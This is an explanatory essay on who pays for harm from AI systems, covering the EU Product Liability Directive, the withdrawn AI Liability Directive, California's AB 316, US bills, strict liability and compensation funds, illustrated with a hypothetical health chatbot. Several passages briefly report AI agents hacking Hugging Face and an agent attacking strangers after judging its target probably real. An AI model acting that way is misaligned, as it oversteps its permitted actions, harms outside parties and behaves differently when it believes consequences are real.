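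AI systems count as products under the new rules, whether they run on the user's phone or on C's servers. But the recitals exclude information, and C will argue that a wrong dose is just information. It could cite *VI v KRONE* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

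The user has a good reply, because the newspaper printed fixed words while C's software produced the dose by running, and the recitals cover damage that software causes "through its execution". Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. The whole claim could still fail on this point, and judges have not yet applied the new wording to a chatbot's answer.

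Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face and the town with the water rumour couldn't use it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for people who say a chatbot caused their psychosis. The user's medical bills and lost earnings qualify, but the retired teacher's $100,000 loss doesn't, because the Directive excludes purely financial losses.

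### When a court presumes a defect or causation

The user can start by suing C alone. A company that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it, and C is also liable for any defective component it integrated. The user could therefore win without learning that A trained the model.

To get evidence from C, the user must present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and a hospital report. The court must then order C to disclose relevant evidence, which could include server logs, safety tests and earlier complaints, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing, and can require C to present technical records in an understandable form. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure before a lawsuit or by companies that aren't being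 sued, so whether the user can get A's training records while suing only C depends on national law.

The user still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court must presume part of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| C fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| C broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
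| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect |
| The chatbot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

Suppose C's logs show that C had switched off its filter for dangerous answers, and the court finds that this made the chatbot defective. An overdose is a typical result of a wrong dose, so the court would presume that the defect caused the illness. The user wouldn't need an expert to replay the conversation 1,000 times to prove causation.

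A company also breaks a mandatory safety rule if its product can't keep the logs the law requires. That will matter less at first, because the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

The rule on excessive difficulty eases the burden of proof most. The Directive's recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The Directive doesn't define "likely", but its recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. The rule should therefore help claimants most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be personally convinced, and may add little in Ireland, where a claimant already needs to show only a probability just over 50%.

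C can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with a pharmacy record showing that the user had taken the same dose for years. National law determines how strong that evidence must be. In the earlier example, the user had read the same wrong dose on an online forum, and there was a 60% chance of an overdose even with a corrected chatbot. That is enough in a country where C only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. German procedure generally requires full proof of the opposite, so C would probably lose there on the same evidence and have to pay for an injury that its defect probably didn't cause.

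### Several companies and one injury

A and B supplied parts of the chatbot, so the user could sue them too. The Directive makes liable companies jointly and severally liable, so C might have to pay the whole $100,000. C could then try to recover the others' Shapley shares from the earlier example, $46,700 from A and $31,700 from B. C can't use a contract to limit what it owes the user, and it owes the same amount even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. C may owe less if the user was careless.

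B counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified A's model outside A's control and then supplied the result. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the model's performance or purpose in a way A's risk assessment hadn't foreseen and also makes the model riskier. This test has no compute threshold, so fine-tuning on ten examples could be enough. B can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't modified. A garage that had only replaced a car's brakes could prove this easily, but B might struggle because fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model.

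The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer doesn't supply commercially. If A were a university that gave its model away, the user could sue C for A's mistake but couldn't sue A. A company that publishes its model's weights for free to attract customers to its cloud service would find it harder to claim the exemption, though the Directive doesn't mention that case.

A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. C cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the court considers the most advanced knowledge available, including published research on models inventing medical facts.

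### How far national laws have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws, and Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as having published bills. A&O Shearman's *Germany* reports that the German parliament gave its bill a first reading in March and that the law is planned to take effect on 9 December.

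If a country misses the deadline, the user generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company such as C. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, and the user may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national versions already differ. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's bill leaves out the defence based on undiscoverable defects, as its existing law does, while nine other countries keep it. Denmark's bill would let courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's would limit orders to existing evidence. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Its members would benefit from a narrow reading of the presumptions, but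 their concern about inconsistent results is fair.

### Why the AI Liability Directive disappeared

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants prove that a company's carelessness affected a model's output. If a claimant proved that the company broke a duty of care, such as a duty to test, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, courts would have presumed that it did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

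That would have helped with A's skipped medical tests, because the user wouldn't have had to trace their effect through the model. The proposal also covered businesses, and financial losses where national law allowed claims for them, so the teacher might have benefited.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Product Liability Directive was not withdrawn, and its recitals expressly include AI systems. The two directives are easy to confuse. Hyperdimensional, for example, says that Europe's liability rules for software don't apply to AI systems.

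The debate reopened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says that several members saw gaps in the protection of people and businesses from AI companies' experiments. Those members have a point, because regulators can fine a company under the AI Act but can't use the fine to compensate Hugging Face.

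### California's AB 316 and the federal proposals

California has taken a much smaller step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If C's agent ordered ten packets of medicine that nobody had told it to order, C couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

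But the law leaves other defences open, including those based on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. C could still argue that the user would have taken the same dose anyway. The law may not change many results, since courts can't make an AI pay and were already unlikely to let a company shift its liability onto one. It could matter more in front of a jury, because some jurors may blame the AI itself, as some mock jurors did in a study by Nguyen and colleagues.

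The AI LEAD Act would go further by creating a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, people could also sue over harm from before the law passed, which raises questions of fairness.

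The bill would settle whether C's chatbot is a product, but the user would still have to connect the chatbot to the illness. The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted more proposals. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). By October, Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

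None of these bills is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Congress could also weaken existing rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, which might include AB 316. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two developers have backed opposing bills in the state on liability for AI catastrophes.

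### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers of the most advanced models liable for harm even if they were careful. He compares building these models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry this kind of strict liability.

Weil's main complaint is that negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a large vehicle. Likewise, a court would ask whether A did the usual safety tests, but probably not whether A should have released the model at all. Developers don't yet know how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a company could follow every standard practice and still release a dangerous one. Porcaro (2026) similarly argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s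 Treat It That Way* that nobody can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure.

Strict liability would spare the user from proving that A skipped a test or that the test would have made a difference. But it could make causation harder to prove. If A is liable simply for supplying the model, a court would naturally compare what happened with what would have happened without the model. In the online forum example, the chance that the chatbot had caused the illness was only 10% under that comparison, but 40% when the court removed just the defect.

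The rule also covers only harm caused by the activity's special danger. It fits an agent that hacks a hospital better than a chatbot that gets a dose wrong, because a misprinted leaflet could contain the same mistake. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies strict liability only to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only developers have access to the evidence. That is a strong argument for dropping proof of fault, but doing so wouldn't help cyberattack victims who can't identify the model involved.

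Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so liability above that amount would not deter the company. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion for one accident. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, courts could spread the cost of a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion across them. If only ten happen, the limit is $100 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. Courts would also have to estimate the size of disasters that never happened, which is much harder than estimating Chevron's share of the warming.

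### Would it stop useful AI?

Hyperdimensional warns that broad liability could halt software innovation. It points out that covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and the internet all developed with some protection from lawsuits. These examples show that protection and innovation often go together, but not that one caused the other, and car makers innovated without such protection.

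Weil replies that strict liability would slow a company down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and that society should want caution at that point. This reply is weak because a company doesn't receive all the benefits of its product. Suppose C's chatbot is worth $10 million a year to its users, who pay $3 million for it, and causes $4 million in injuries. Society gains $6 million, but C would lose $1 million a year if it paid for every injury. C could raise its prices, as Weil suggests, but many people who need free medical information can't pay more.

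Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the rule could also discourage open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes its weights can't charge for the risk or recall the model. If A had to pay for C's mistakes anyway, it might prefer to run its own health chatbot.

As a compromise, Hyperdimensional suggests protecting companies that follow agreed best practices. Weil would object that those practices may not be good enough. Developers know how to test a chatbot for dangerous dosing advice and filter it out, so protecting a company that does this properly seems reasonable. Weil's objection is stronger for agents, because developers are much less able to guarantee that an agent won't attack strangers, as Mythos 5 did after identifying its target as probably real.

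### Charging oil companies through climate superfunds

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage without linking any company to a particular flood. They took the idea from the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Both states charge only companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions, counting from 1995 in Vermont and from 2000 in New York. New York's formula is:

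company's payment = $75 billion × company's emissions / all covered companies' emissions

If a company accounted for 10 billion of the covered companies' 200 billion tonnes of emissions, it would owe 5% of the fixed $75 billion total, or $3.75 billion. Vermont's law has no fixed total, so the state's treasurer has to estimate what the emissions have cost the state. Each company then pays in proportion to its emissions.

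The money goes to the state for projects such as stronger drains and sea walls, so a shopkeeper whose stock was ruined in a flood gets nothing directly. The formula divides the cost among producers fairly accurately, since a tonne of emissions has the same effect whoever sold the fuel. The total is less certain. New York's legislators set it at $75 billion, so no court has to find that the companies caused that much damage.

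These charges also do little to prevent future harm, because a company can't reduce the emissions it has already caused. They would deter a company only if it expected similar charges on its future sales.

Opponents quickly challenged the superfund laws in court. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, a group of states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025, and the federal government sued both states that May. They argued that federal law governs emissions that cross state borders, and that states can't punish companies for sales that were legal at the time. The Supreme Court's decision in *Suncor v. Boulder* could settle much of the first argument. A superfund law avoids the dispute over what caused each flood, but the state then faces a constitutional dispute that is just as hard to win.

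Hilbert suggests copying the federal Superfund law for AI, so that each company in the supply chain would pay its share unless it proved otherwise. Superfund itself can be harsher, because judges have often made one company pay for an entire clean-up unless it could show how to divide the damage. An AI company could rarely show this for a faulty answer that also depended on other companies.

### The US vaccine fund

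Hilbert also suggests a tax like the one that funds compensation for vaccine injuries in the United States. Manufacturers pay 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so they pay $2.25 in tax on each dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They pass most of the tax on to buyers. Someone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must normally claim from the fund before suing the manufacturer, and the claim doesn't require proof of a defect or carelessness.

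The government publishes a table of injuries and time limits. For example, if a severe allergic reaction begins within four hours of a measles vaccination, the fund presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with injuries outside the table have to prove causation themselves.

This is quicker and cheaper than a trial, but less accurate. Some people who fall ill within the time limit would have fallen ill anyway, and some who fall ill outside it were injured by the vaccine but can't prove it. According to Hilbert, about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements show that a fund can pay people while the cause remains uncertain, but they aren't evidence that vaccines are dangerous.

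An AI version of the table could list overdoses that occur within two days of a recorded answer recommending too much medicine. The health chatbot's user would qualify easily. Psychosis that developed after six months of conversations would be much harder to fit into a table, because it has many causes and no clear starting point.

### What a levy on AI would do to safety

The government would also have to choose what to tax to pay for the fund. Training compute is a poor measure of harm, so the government might charge each company by the number of health questions its chatbot answers. Suppose C's chatbot and a rival's answer the same number, but C's injures 900 people a year and the rival's injures 100. If each injury costs $100,000, the fund needs $100 million a year, and each company pays $50 million, although C caused $90 million of the harm.

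Suppose C could halve the injuries it causes, preventing $45 million of harm, by spending $30 million on better testing. If C were liable for the injuries it caused, testing would save it $15 million overall, so it would test. Under the levy, the total bill would fall to $55 million and C's half would fall from $50 million to $27.5 million. C would save $22.5 million but spend $30 million, so it would have no financial reason to test. With ten companies of equal size, C's share of the levy would fall by only $4.5 million.

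The tax on vaccine makers gives them the same weak incentive, but American regulators approve vaccines before sale and oversee their manufacture. No comparable system exists for AI models. A government could instead charge companies with bad records a higher levy, as insurers do with drivers. That would restore much of the incentive, but investigators would again have to identify whose model was involved in each injury. They could skip the harder question of whether the model caused it and rely on average rates.

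Another model is the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear reactor operators carry their own insurance and jointly pay for damage beyond it, up to a cap. Hyperdimensional suggests that a similar scheme might eventually suit AI catastrophes. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but does little to prevent disasters, because companies have no financial reason to avoid harm above it. He adds that regulators don't yet know how to make advanced AI safe, as they do with nuclear plants.

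A narrower fund would avoid most of these problems by paying only when nobody else can. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does this for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, using a levy on insurers. Drivers who are identified and insured remain liable as usual. An AI equivalent could pay the patient who used a website that has since closed, or the customers of a bankrupt chatbot company. The patient would still have to show that an AI system caused the injury, but not which of thousands of altered models it was. The Product Liability Directive already allows EU countries to set up such schemes, preferably without public money.
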